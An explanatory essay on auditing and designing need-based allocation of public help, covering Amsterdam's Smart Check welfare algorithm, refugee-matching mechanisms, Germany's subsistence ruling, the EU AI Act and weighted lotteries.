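An agency that finds too many people in need below its cut-off can improve the model or find more places. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, worked out when each does more good. They measure success by the share of the worst-off people whom an agency reaches, and define

prediction-access ratio = gain from more capacity / gain from better prediction.

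A model's R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that it explains. If screening an extra 1 per cent of the population reaches 2 per cent more of the people in need, and raising R² by one percentage point reaches 1 per cent more, the ratio is 2. The agency should then expand screening unless that costs more than twice as much as improving the model.

Better prediction helps most when the model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and capacity matches the number of people in need. Between those extremes, expanding capacity usually helps more. In a simplified mathematical model, the ratio of the gain from expanding capacity to the gain from better prediction is at least 1 whenever predictions explain 15 to 85 per cent of the variation and the agency can screen no more people than are in need. If 20 per cent of people are in need and the agency can reach only 5 per cent,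 it will miss three quarters of those in need even with a perfect model.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, some of whom had been unemployed more than once. Their model explained only 15 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed out of work, which is typical of such predictions. About 15 per cent of the spells of unemployment lasted over a year. Screening a tenth of cases caught 28 per cent of these long spells, and screening a quarter caught 56 per cent. To catch three quarters, an employment office would have to screen about 40 per cent of cases. A decision tree that fits on a sheet of paper did slightly worse than the full model, and the researchers calculate how many extra screenings would make up for the difference.

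This is good advice for an office deciding whom to call for an interview, where an unnecessary call does little harm. It applies less well to housing, because a flat given to the wrong household can't go to the right one. A percentage point of R² also can't be compared directly with a percentage point of capacity, so an agency needs to know what each would cost before it can use the ratio. Still, auditors who examine only the model may recommend another year of data work when the same money would pay for more carers.

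### The rule that came before

An auditor can easily show that a model makes mistakes, but the agency still needs some way to allocate help. In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang argue that researchers should compare a model with the method it would replace, which in American social policy is usually a set of hand-made categories.

Waiting lists for housing vouchers and formulas for school funding can both use categories to decide who gets help. Categories let officials give weight to several ideas of who deserves help without reducing them to one prediction, but they also leave room for influence and stigma. The McCourt School's *How do policymakers decide whom to help?* reports that points systems for vouchers often rank homelessness below old age and disability. Johnson suggests that groups representing older and disabled people may have more political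 power. The ranking could also reflect a sincere view about who should come first, so an auditor would have to read the records of how officials chose it.

The fairest way to compare a need model with the old categories is to run both on the same past applicants and judge them by evidence that neither used. Suppose that, of 200 households in serious need, the old categories would have reached 90 and the model would reach 120. The model reaches more households overall, but it may add 45 and miss 15 that the categories would have reached. The auditor should find out what those 15 have in common. If most are families with little data on file, the agency could keep the old rule for such families.

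A model that outperforms the old rule may still be poor, because the old rule may have been as bad as the VI-SPDAT. The comparison mainly keeps an agency from rejecting a flawed model and unknowingly returning to a worse rule.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made this comparison and published enough for outsiders to check it. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications by how likely they were to contain errors worth investigating, and did not estimate need. A wrongly flagged applicant might have to hand over bank statements or receive a home visit from an investigator while waiting for money.

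The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
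| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken. The measures conflict because investigators had judged the two groups worth investigating at different rates, which the figures imply were about 60 per cent for the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47 per cent for the Dutch. If the investigators were prejudiced, their prejudice caused some of that difference, and comparing the model's results with their labels could not reveal it.

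The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged. In training, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants' past applications with errors and more weight to those without errors. It then tried the new version on live applications in 2023. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, in tests | Reweighted model, live pilot |
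|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Almost equal | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The model had also seemed about 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in the city's tests. In the pilot it was no better at finding applications worth investigating, and it flagged more people. According to Lighthouse Reports, this was probably because the model's cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half the training cases had been worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance, as the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications.

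Reweighting also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of mistaken flags, an effect the city had not looked for. It made the model more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not tested.

Amsterdam stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on the project and €35,000 on consultants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) points out that the city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Stopping was reasonable, since the model had faults and had not improved accuracy. But it did not reduce the caseworkers' bias, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the problem.

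An auditor of a need model should follow the same stages as this test but look for a different error. A need model harms people by wrongly passing them over, not by wrongly flagging them as Smart Check did, so the auditor should compare exclusion error between groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Anyone that model flagged by mistake would receive an unnecessary letter.

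### Getting hold of the evidence

Outsiders could audit Smart Check because Amsterdam answered a public-records request promptly. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual files, so journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for eight ways of grouping applicants. The journalists had to trust the city's results. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its new figures differed from its published ones by more than rounding. Other agencies could still use this arrangement to allow an audit without exposing anyone's records.

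Information about government algorithms is often hard to obtain. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) reports that lawyers challenging Michigan's unemployment fraud system "still don't have full clarity" about its design. They learned most of what they know through lawsuits. Journalists working on another investigation needed nearly two years to obtain their material.

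Even without access to the model, auditors can use documents to find out whether anyone raised a problem before a system was used, which no statistical test could show. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* describes a Dutch system for deciding where refugees should live. A report written before the system's pilot warned that some variables clearly related to ethnicity and created a high risk of discrimination, but the pilot went ahead.

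A public register is a weaker source because the agency writes its own entry, so an auditor should test the claims in it. The *Researchworthiness* entry in Amsterdam's Algorithm Register correctly lists Smart Check as out of use. But as of its last change in September 2025, it still described the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases. The pilot results had contradicted both claims two years earlier.

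### What a person can do about a wrong result

Audits find patterns, but they usually come too late to help a person whose care has just been cut. Suppose a woman's care is due to fall from 30 hours a week to 20. A notice before the cut gives her time to object while she still has her carers, but she can't argue effectively unless it also gives reasons. If the letter explains that she will lose eight hours because an assessor recorded that she can dress herself, and two because her son lives with her, she knows what to dispute. The Arkansas notices did not explain the reasons for cuts adequately.

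An applicant may discover that the agency's data still counts her son as part of her household, though he moved out in March. To fix this, she needs a right to correct the data and have the agency redo the calculation. Applicants for South Africa's grant lacked this right, even on appeal.

Correcting the data won't help an applicant whose answers are all accurate but whose 20 hours are still too few. She may have two conditions that are manageable separately but not together, while the formula just adds their points. Officials then need the power to award more than the formula allows, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended for aged care in Australia. They should have to record a reason each time, so that an auditor can check whether they use the power mainly for applicants who are good at complaining.

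Human review also has to come before the harm. Three employees handled each Smart Check flag before anyone decided the application. This prevented automatic refusals, but a wrongly flagged applicant could still be investigated if the first employee agreed with the flag.

When few people appeal, the decisions may be sound, but it is equally possible that people didn't understand the letter or were too ill to respond. Agencies often cite the low number as evidence that their decisions are sound. A reviewer can test this by reopening a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. If she changes as large a share of these as of the appealed ones, the appeal system is missing most of the errors.

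The reasons an agency gives also depend on what its model predicts. *Prediction, Performativity and Potential Outcomes* argues that predictions can serve as public reasons if they estimate what would happen under each possible decision. An applicant or her caseworker can dispute a statement such as "We expect you to spend 40 nights in settled housing without this flat and 140 with it", but not one such as "Your score is 6".

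### The German court and the subsistence minimum

Courts seldom decide how much help a person needs, but they can require a government to show how it calculated the amount. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did so in February 2010, when it reviewed the basic benefit for unemployed people and their families. It held that the constitution guarantees everyone the means for physical survival and for a minimum of social, cultural and political life. Parliament may choose the amount, but the amount must cover everything necessary and be calculated transparently and consistently from reliable figures.

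The adult benefit had started at €345 a month in 2005. Officials had calculated it from what the poorest fifth of single-person households spent, leaving out those on social assistance, and deducted spending they considered unnecessary. The court accepted this method but found that they had not followed it properly. They had made deductions for furs, tailored clothes and gliders without checking whether poor households bought any. They had left out education entirely without explaining why. They had also updated the amount in line with changes in pensions, which had no connection with the cost of subsistence.

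Children under 14 received 60 per cent of the adult rate, and nobody had studied what children need. The court objected that the rate ignored costs such as schoolbooks. It also held that a person with an unusual and continuing need must be able to get more, since an average can't cover it.

The court did not find the amounts plainly too low, and gave parliament until the end of the year to recalculate them. The new adult rate in January 2011 was €364, €5 more than before. Campaigners who had hoped for a large increase were disappointed, but the ruling gave later claimants a published calculation to challenge.

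Any auditor can apply the court's test to a computed minimum by asking whether each deduction has a figure and a reason, and whether officials followed their own method throughout. The test is less likely to show that the method measures the wrong thing. Spending by the poorest fifth of households depends on what they can afford, so if they all go without dental care, a consistent calculation will leave it out too.

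### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes some of these checks, although they don't yet apply to AI systems used for public benefits. The Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Its provider must manage risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. An authority must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to act, and tell people that it is using the system on them. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

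These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems that control access to essential services. For systems already in service by then, public authorities will have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner.

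The Act would have required much of what Amsterdam did voluntarily, and Amsterdam's experience suggests that a carefully prepared model can still fail in use. Monitoring after launch, which the Act also requires, may therefore matter more than the paperwork before it. The Act has a larger gap for need scores, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only apply rules written entirely by people. A hand-made points system could be used to refuse someone home care without triggering any of these duties, while a model that predicted her needs more accurately would be subject to all of them.

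## Rules that secure a minimum and leave the rest to choice

Even if an agency calculates a minimum carefully enough to satisfy the German court, an applicant may want more, less, or the same amount in another form. The agency then needs to know when its calculation should prevail over her request.

### When the minimum should prevail

The agency's case is strongest when other people have claims on the same good. If a woman assessed as needing nine hours of care a week asks for fifteen, and there are no spare carers, the extra six hours must come from other clients. Scarcity justifies refusing her more than the minimum, but not pressing the minimum on someone who wants less, since another person can use whatever she turns down. One objection is that governments create much of the scarcity themselves. When a legislature halves the care budget, every client has to compete with the others for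 hours, and officials can refuse almost any request by citing other clients' needs. This objection doesn't help the official who has to divide up this week's hours, but it is a good reason to publish how many hours of assessed need go unmet.

The agency should also be able to name the harm that the minimum prevents and show that it does so. Suppose that 5 in 100 people with this woman's assessment have a bad fall within a year if they get nine hours, and 15 in 100 do if they get six. She can weigh that difference, but 85 in 100 people would avoid a bad fall on six hours, and she may have good reason to think she is one of them. She may also care more about some other harm. Even if Elaine McDonald's council had proved that incontinence pads prevented falls, McDonald could still have objected that they took away her dignity.

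A computed minimum is a better guide to who comes first and how much each person gets than to what form the help should take. But forms of help often differ in price. A night carer would have cost McDonald's council far more than pads, so her choice of form was also a choice about amount. An agency can work out what the cheapest adequate help would cost and let the person spend that sum differently, but this is little use to someone who wants more expensive help and can't afford the difference.

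Adults have authority over their own lives, but that doesn't extend to letting a child go hungry. If an adult's refusal of help would harm a dependant, the dependant is entitled to the minimum, and the adult's wishes mainly affect how the agency provides it. The danger is that officials will use children as a reason to supervise poor parents in ways that nobody supervises rich ones. Frightened parents might then stop applying, which would leave their children worse off.

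Finally, the person must be able to contest the result. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026) studied an algorithm that places refugees in the Netherlands and found that refugees and reception officers had become less able to challenge its decisions. Even a good appeal system has limits, because correcting a mistake about one person doesn't fix a badly chosen minimum.

An agency can justify refusing a request for more when resources are scarce, a harm is proven and the person has a right of appeal. These conditions don't entitle it to impose help on a competent adult whose refusal would harm no one else.

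### Four people who want less

A man who turns down lentils and vegetables from a food bank harms mainly himself, and someone else can eat them. The food bank should find out whether he has a stove and can chew the food, and it should keep the offer open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a sensible policy on needs gives people options and leaves the final choice to them. It adds that choice sometimes has no value. For example, a village that gets clean water has no reason to keep its polluted well open. Food is different because people have many reasons to prefer one kind to another. The man's refusal doesn't strengthen his claim to anything else, such as help with a monument like the one in Scanlon's example.

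Some recent writers on AI also defend his right to choose. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They want users and communities to decide which goals a system pursues, though they do not think it should satisfy every preference, appropriate or not. They contrast "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to hold them to their own deeper goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. If the man asks a food service in January to leave out sweets, it may reasonably refuse him sweets in March. Refusing them without such a request would impose the service's own idea of a good diet on him.

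The distinction is useful, but it is harder to apply to welfare than to an app that people can delete. Consent means little if the only food bank in town requires it. Letting communities choose the goals also doesn't help a member who wants sweets when most of the others vote for vegetables. And even real consent is no guide to what to do when other people have claims on the same food.

If a parent refuses the food on behalf of a child, the agency has to make sure that the child eats, but it should first ask why the parent refused. The child may have an allergy, the food may break a religious rule, or the family may live in a hostel without a kitchen. In each case the parent is rejecting one way of meeting the need, and the agency can offer another. If the parent refuses every adequate alternative and the child is losing weight, the child's need should prevail. Any decision to override the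 parent should then come from child protection staff and a court, who can hear the parent's side, and should not rest on a food programme's score alone.

A homeless woman who refuses a shelter may be afraid of theft, or the shelter may not admit her dog. The bed can go to someone else that night, but the agency shouldn't treat her refusal of a shelter as evidence that she doesn't need a flat, although Waldinger's findings on public housing show why officials find refusals informative. Using a model that counts only recorded homelessness, as Allegheny County's does, may automatically lead to that mistake. On a freezing night the danger is much greater, and staff should go back and repeat the offer. They may have to act against her wishes if she can't understand the danger, but a high need score doesn't show whether she can.

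The last person asks for six hours of care when the model assigns nine. She should get six, and the agency should keep the other three available in case she changes her mind. It should record both figures, because a model later trained only on the six would underestimate the needs of people like her. If staff suspect that she has lowered her expectations or that her son wants fewer strangers in the house, they can speak to her alone and offer her a few weeks at nine hours. An agency short of carers has a motive to skip this conversation, so an auditor should check whether some assessors' clients ask for less than the model assigns unusually often.

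### Needs first, then equal shares

An agency that has met everyone's needs may have something left over. The economist Leigh Tesfatsion (1985), in *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes*, asked how a group should divide a resource if it knows what each member needs to survive but not how much each would enjoy having more. Under certain assumptions, the best rule is to meet every need and then split the surplus equally. With n people, person i receives

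shareᵢ = needᵢ + (total − sum of all needs) / n.

Suppose there are 100 units, and three people need 20, 30 and 10. Their needs come to 60, which leaves 40 units to share.

| Person | Need | Share of the surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 13⅓ | 33⅓ |
| Ben | 30 | 13⅓ | 43⅓ |
| Cleo | 10 | 13⅓ | 23⅓ |

An equal split is best because nobody knows who would gain most from the surplus. Suppose two people share 40 surplus units, and one gets twice as much satisfaction as the other from any given amount, but each is equally likely to be that person. If satisfaction rises with the square root of the amount, giving each person 20 units produces an expected total of about 13.4. Giving one 30 and the other 10 produces about 13.0, because an extra unit adds less satisfaction for someone who already has many.

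Tesfatsion's proof assumes that the group knows everyone's needs and has enough to meet them. The group is uncertain who has which tastes, and must consider every way of matching tastes to people equally likely. The proof also assumes that each extra unit above subsistence adds less to welfare than the one before, and that a person with no more than the subsistence amount has zero welfare, which Tesfatsion equates with death.

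The group must also decide in advance to meet every need, because maximising welfare doesn't guarantee this. In one of Tesfatsion's examples, two people share a cake. One can survive without any, but the other needs a fixed part to live. Once that part exceeds 24 per cent of the cake, expected total welfare is highest if the first person gets the whole cake and the second dies, because the cake used to keep the second person alive adds nothing to the total. Tesfatsion concludes that the right to subsistence has to come before the welfare calculation, unless everyone regards death as infinitely bad. Her theorem therefore supports splitting the surplus equally, but the guaranteed minimum needs a separate moral defence.

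If the group is also uncertain about needs, the best rule depends on what it means to fall short of one. When falling short means death, there is no general answer. When it means falling below a poverty line, and nobody seems more likely than anyone else to have a high need, the best rule is to divide everything equally, so Ana, Ben and Cleo would get 33⅓ units each. This suggests that an agency should depart from equal shares only as far as it can tell people's needs apart.

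Under Tesfatsion's rule, everyone gets the same amount of the surplus, so people gain nothing by exaggerating how much they want it, but they do gain by exaggerating their needs. If Ben claims to need 33 units instead of 30, his total rises by 2, and Ana and Cleo get less. An agency could pay the surplus in money and let people spend it as they like, but it would still require an independent assessment of their needs.

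### When the floor costs too much

Now suppose that Ana needs 60 units, Ben 50 and Cleo 40. Together they need 150 units, but there are still only 100. Tesfatsion's formula would leave each of them 16⅔ units short. If a shortfall means death, all three would die when the group could have saved two of them, so she rejects the formula in such cases.

The table compares other rules. The rule of fully meeting as many needs as possible has two versions, because the group can save Cleo along with either Ben or Ana. The rule of helping the worst-off first also has two versions. One fully meets the largest need before moving to the next, and the other gives each unit to whoever is furthest from having enough at that point.

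| Rule | Ana gets | Ben gets | Cleo gets | Needs met in full | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional cuts | 40 | 33⅓ | 26⅔ | 0 | 20 |
| As many needs in full as possible, with Ben | 10 | 50 | 40 | 2 | 50 |
| As many needs in full as possible, with Ana | 60 | 0 | 40 | 2 | 50 |
| Worst-off first, largest need in full | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Worst-off first, unit by unit | 43⅓ | 33⅓ | 23⅓ | 0 | 16⅔ |

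Every rule leaves a total of 50 units of need unmet, so an instruction to minimise unmet need can't decide between them. The choice depends largely on how much partial help is worth. Someone who needs 60 minutes of help in the morning is much better off with 40 minutes than with none, but two thirds of a month's rent may not prevent an eviction. If partial help is useless, the agency should meet as many needs in full as it can. That rule is biased too, because it always serves Cleo, whose need takes the fewest units to meet.

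Proportional cuts give everyone two thirds of what they need, which looks fair, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people with larger needs end up further from having enough. Here Ana is 20 units short, and Cleo is 13⅓ short. Equalising the shortfalls avoids this, but if some people benefit very little from help, an agency could spend everything on a few very ill patients, hardly improve their condition and neglect others whom it could have cured.

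The philosopher Roger Crisp defends a compromise that multiplies each gain by a weight reflecting how badly off the person was to begin with. If the weights are proportional to the original need, a unit of need met for Ana counts 1.5 times as much as one met for Cleo. Ana therefore comes first unless the same resources would meet more than 1.5 times as much need for Cleo. But enough small gains can still outweigh a large one, so an agency using this rule might relieve thousands of headaches and refuse someone a kidney transplant. Crisp responds by setting trivial needs aside until the agency has dealt with the serious ones. The agency then has to decide what counts as trivial, and its officials will be tempted to include more needs in that category when money is short.

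### A floor under the average

The rules so far secure a minimum amount and leave its use to the person. A refugee placement office can't do this, because a family lives in one town at a time. Governments often want refugees to find work quickly, while the refugees may care more about living near relatives. *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller, 2019) proposes a constrained priority mechanism that follows families' preferences as long as average predicted employment stays above a minimum.

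1. The agency predicts each family's chance of employment in each town. It sets a minimum average and checks that some placement of all the families can reach it.
2. Each family ranks the towns it has a preference between, and the agency puts the families in random order.
3. Each family in turn gets its highest-ranked town that has a free place, provided that the agency could still place everyone else so that the average reaches the minimum.
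4. If none of the towns a family ranked qualifies, it waits until the end. The agency then places all the waiting families where their predicted employment is highest.

A family can't gain by lying about its preferences, because its list doesn't affect which towns are open to it when its turn comes. This holds only if the family has no preference between the towns it leaves unranked. A family that leaves towns out because it knows nothing about them might have done better with a different list.

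In a small example from the paper, two families choose among three towns with one place each. The percentages are their predicted chances of employment, and the minimum average is 45 per cent.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | Town A (10%) | Town B (50%) | Town C (90%) |
| Family 2 | Town A (10%) | Town C (50%) | Town B (90%) |

Family 1 goes first and asks for town A. The agency can allow this, because sending family 2 to B would bring the average to 50 per cent. But family 2 must then go to B, its last choice, since C would bring the average down to 30 per cent.

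The average is above the minimum, yet family 1 has only a 10 per cent chance of finding work. A minimum average does not protect individual families, because one family's good prospects can make up for another's bad ones. The agency could instead have given both families their second choices, with a 50 per cent chance of work each, but the mechanism never does this, whichever family goes first. A minimum of 40 per cent for each family would produce this allocation by ruling out town A for both. An individual minimum also has drawbacks, since some families may not have a 40 per cent chance anywhere, and others may willingly accept a lower chance of work to live near a sister. Where to live is mostly a choice about the form of help, so the case for overriding such a family is weak unless its children would suffer or the burden on others is large.

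Acharya and colleagues simulated the mechanism on 561 refugee families who arrived in the United States in the third quarter of 2016. Under the agency's actual placements, employment after 90 days was 34 per cent. With a floor too low to affect anyone's placement, predicted employment was 41 per cent, and 25 per cent of families got one of their top three towns. With the highest floor possible, predicted employment rose to 52 per cent, and the share of families who got one of their top three towns fell to 15 per cent.

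The rise in predicted employment from 34 to 41 per cent came partly from limiting how many towns families ranked. The simulated families ranked only ten of about 40 towns, and the algorithm sent those who missed out on all ten to the towns where they seemed most likely to find work. When the families ranked every town, predicted employment was 36 per cent.

The preferences were also estimates. Nobody had asked the families where they wanted to live, so the researchers inferred it from which refugees had moved away from which towns. The resulting preferences were very similar across families, which made it hard to satisfy many of them at once. *Optimizing Sponsored Humanitarian Parole* (2023) found that refugees' preferences over locations were diverse. If so, a mechanism that asked people could do better than the simulation suggests. Asking is feasible, as a German project used preference-based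 matching to place 137 people from Ukraine in eight municipalities in 2023 and 2024, according to Berlin Governance Platform's *Re:MatchJob*.

An algorithm that sends each family to the town with the highest predicted employment tends to pick towns where the prediction is too high, an effect called the winner's curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, built simulated refugee data in which no placement method could beat random assignment. The usual evaluation method still showed employment gains of around 60 per cent.

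Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by checking the predictions against real American outcomes. They could do this because a resettlement agency had placed families almost at random, so some happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. On the data from the original 2018 study, the old method estimated a gain of 13 percentage points. Three methods that used the actual outcomes estimated gains of 10 to 14 points, although two of the three confidence intervals included zero. The gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain. Two of the researchers had also helped design the constrained priority mechanism.

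An average can also hide errors that fall on particular groups. In *Beyond Proxy Variables*, Strasser Ceballos, Novotny and Kern applied the same kind of model to refugees in Germany. Among people who did find work, the model more often failed to predict it for women, people born in Iraq and members of less common religions. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* argues that, for some groups of arrivals, this kind of matching could produce less employment than the policy it replaced. A government that adopts a floor should therefore check actual employment for each group, since a family with a prediction above the floor may still not find work.

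### Drawing lots

The constrained priority mechanism lets families choose in random order because there is no reason for one family to choose before another. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, want agencies to use chance much more widely. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. Broome thinks two patients with equal claims to a kidney should have equal chances of getting it. He finds it implausible that a patient whose claim is only slightly weaker should have no chance, so he proposes a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims bring better chances. If three households have claims of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on one flat, their chances are 50, 44 and 6 per cent.

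Jain and colleagues also argue that a strict ranking implies more precision than the scores have. Suppose two applicants score 18 and 17, and each score is typically off by 2 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the agency knows nothing else about the applicants, the one with the lower score has about a 36 per cent chance of being the needier. A ranking still puts the higher scorer first every time. It can also exclude the same person year after year, while someone with an even chance in each of three annual lotteries has a one in eight chance of losing all three. Lotteries also create comparable groups of people with and without help, which an agency needs to estimate expected benefit.

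A 64 per cent chance of choosing the needier applicant is still better than the 50 per cent that a coin toss offers. A lottery with equal chances ignores that information, and a weighted one uses only some of it. Broome's lottery would also sometimes give the flat to the household with a claim of 0.1 and leave the one with 0.9 in its car. Broome regards the chance itself as a kind of substitute for the good, but the household that loses would still be sleeping in its car in winter. Officials who can draw lots may also stop looking for facts that would distinguish between the applicants.

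Critics of Broome add that nobody knows how to calculate the strength of a claim. Jain and colleagues answer that every way of allocating resources faces this problem. That is true, but the problem is worse for a weighted lottery, because the agency must know how much stronger one claim is than another, rather than just which is stronger, as in a ranking.

Most of these objections are much weaker when the lottery includes only people whom the model can't reliably tell apart. Research funders already use partial lotteries of this kind, funding the best proposals, rejecting the worst and drawing lots among the rest. But the cut-off problem reappears at the edges of the middle group. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with two awards for eight proposals, in which one extra point from one reviewer raises a proposal's chance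 of an award from zero to a third.

They recommend a rule under which chances rise steadily with the score. The agency multiplies each score by a fixed number, then adds or subtracts the same amount for everyone so that the expected number of winners equals the number of places. A result below 0 means no chance, and a result above 1 means a guaranteed place. Suppose four households score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and there are two flats. Doubling the scores and subtracting 0.6 gives chances of 0, 20, 80 and 100 per cent. If the second household's score rises to 0.45, its chance rises only to 25 per cent, and the third household's falls to 75 per cent.

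This smoothness lowers the expected benefit if the scores measure the value of housing each household. Choosing the top two produces 1.6, while the lottery produces 1.54 on average. Multiplying by a larger number would reduce the loss but make the chances more sensitive to small changes. An agency can choose the number by checking how much scores vary when a second assessor visits the same people.

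Goldberg and colleagues tested their rule on grant applications and conference papers. Researchers can usually submit a rejected paper elsewhere, but a household that loses the draw for a flat may spend the winter in a car. A housing office therefore has more reason than a research funder to look at borderline cases again before drawing lots.
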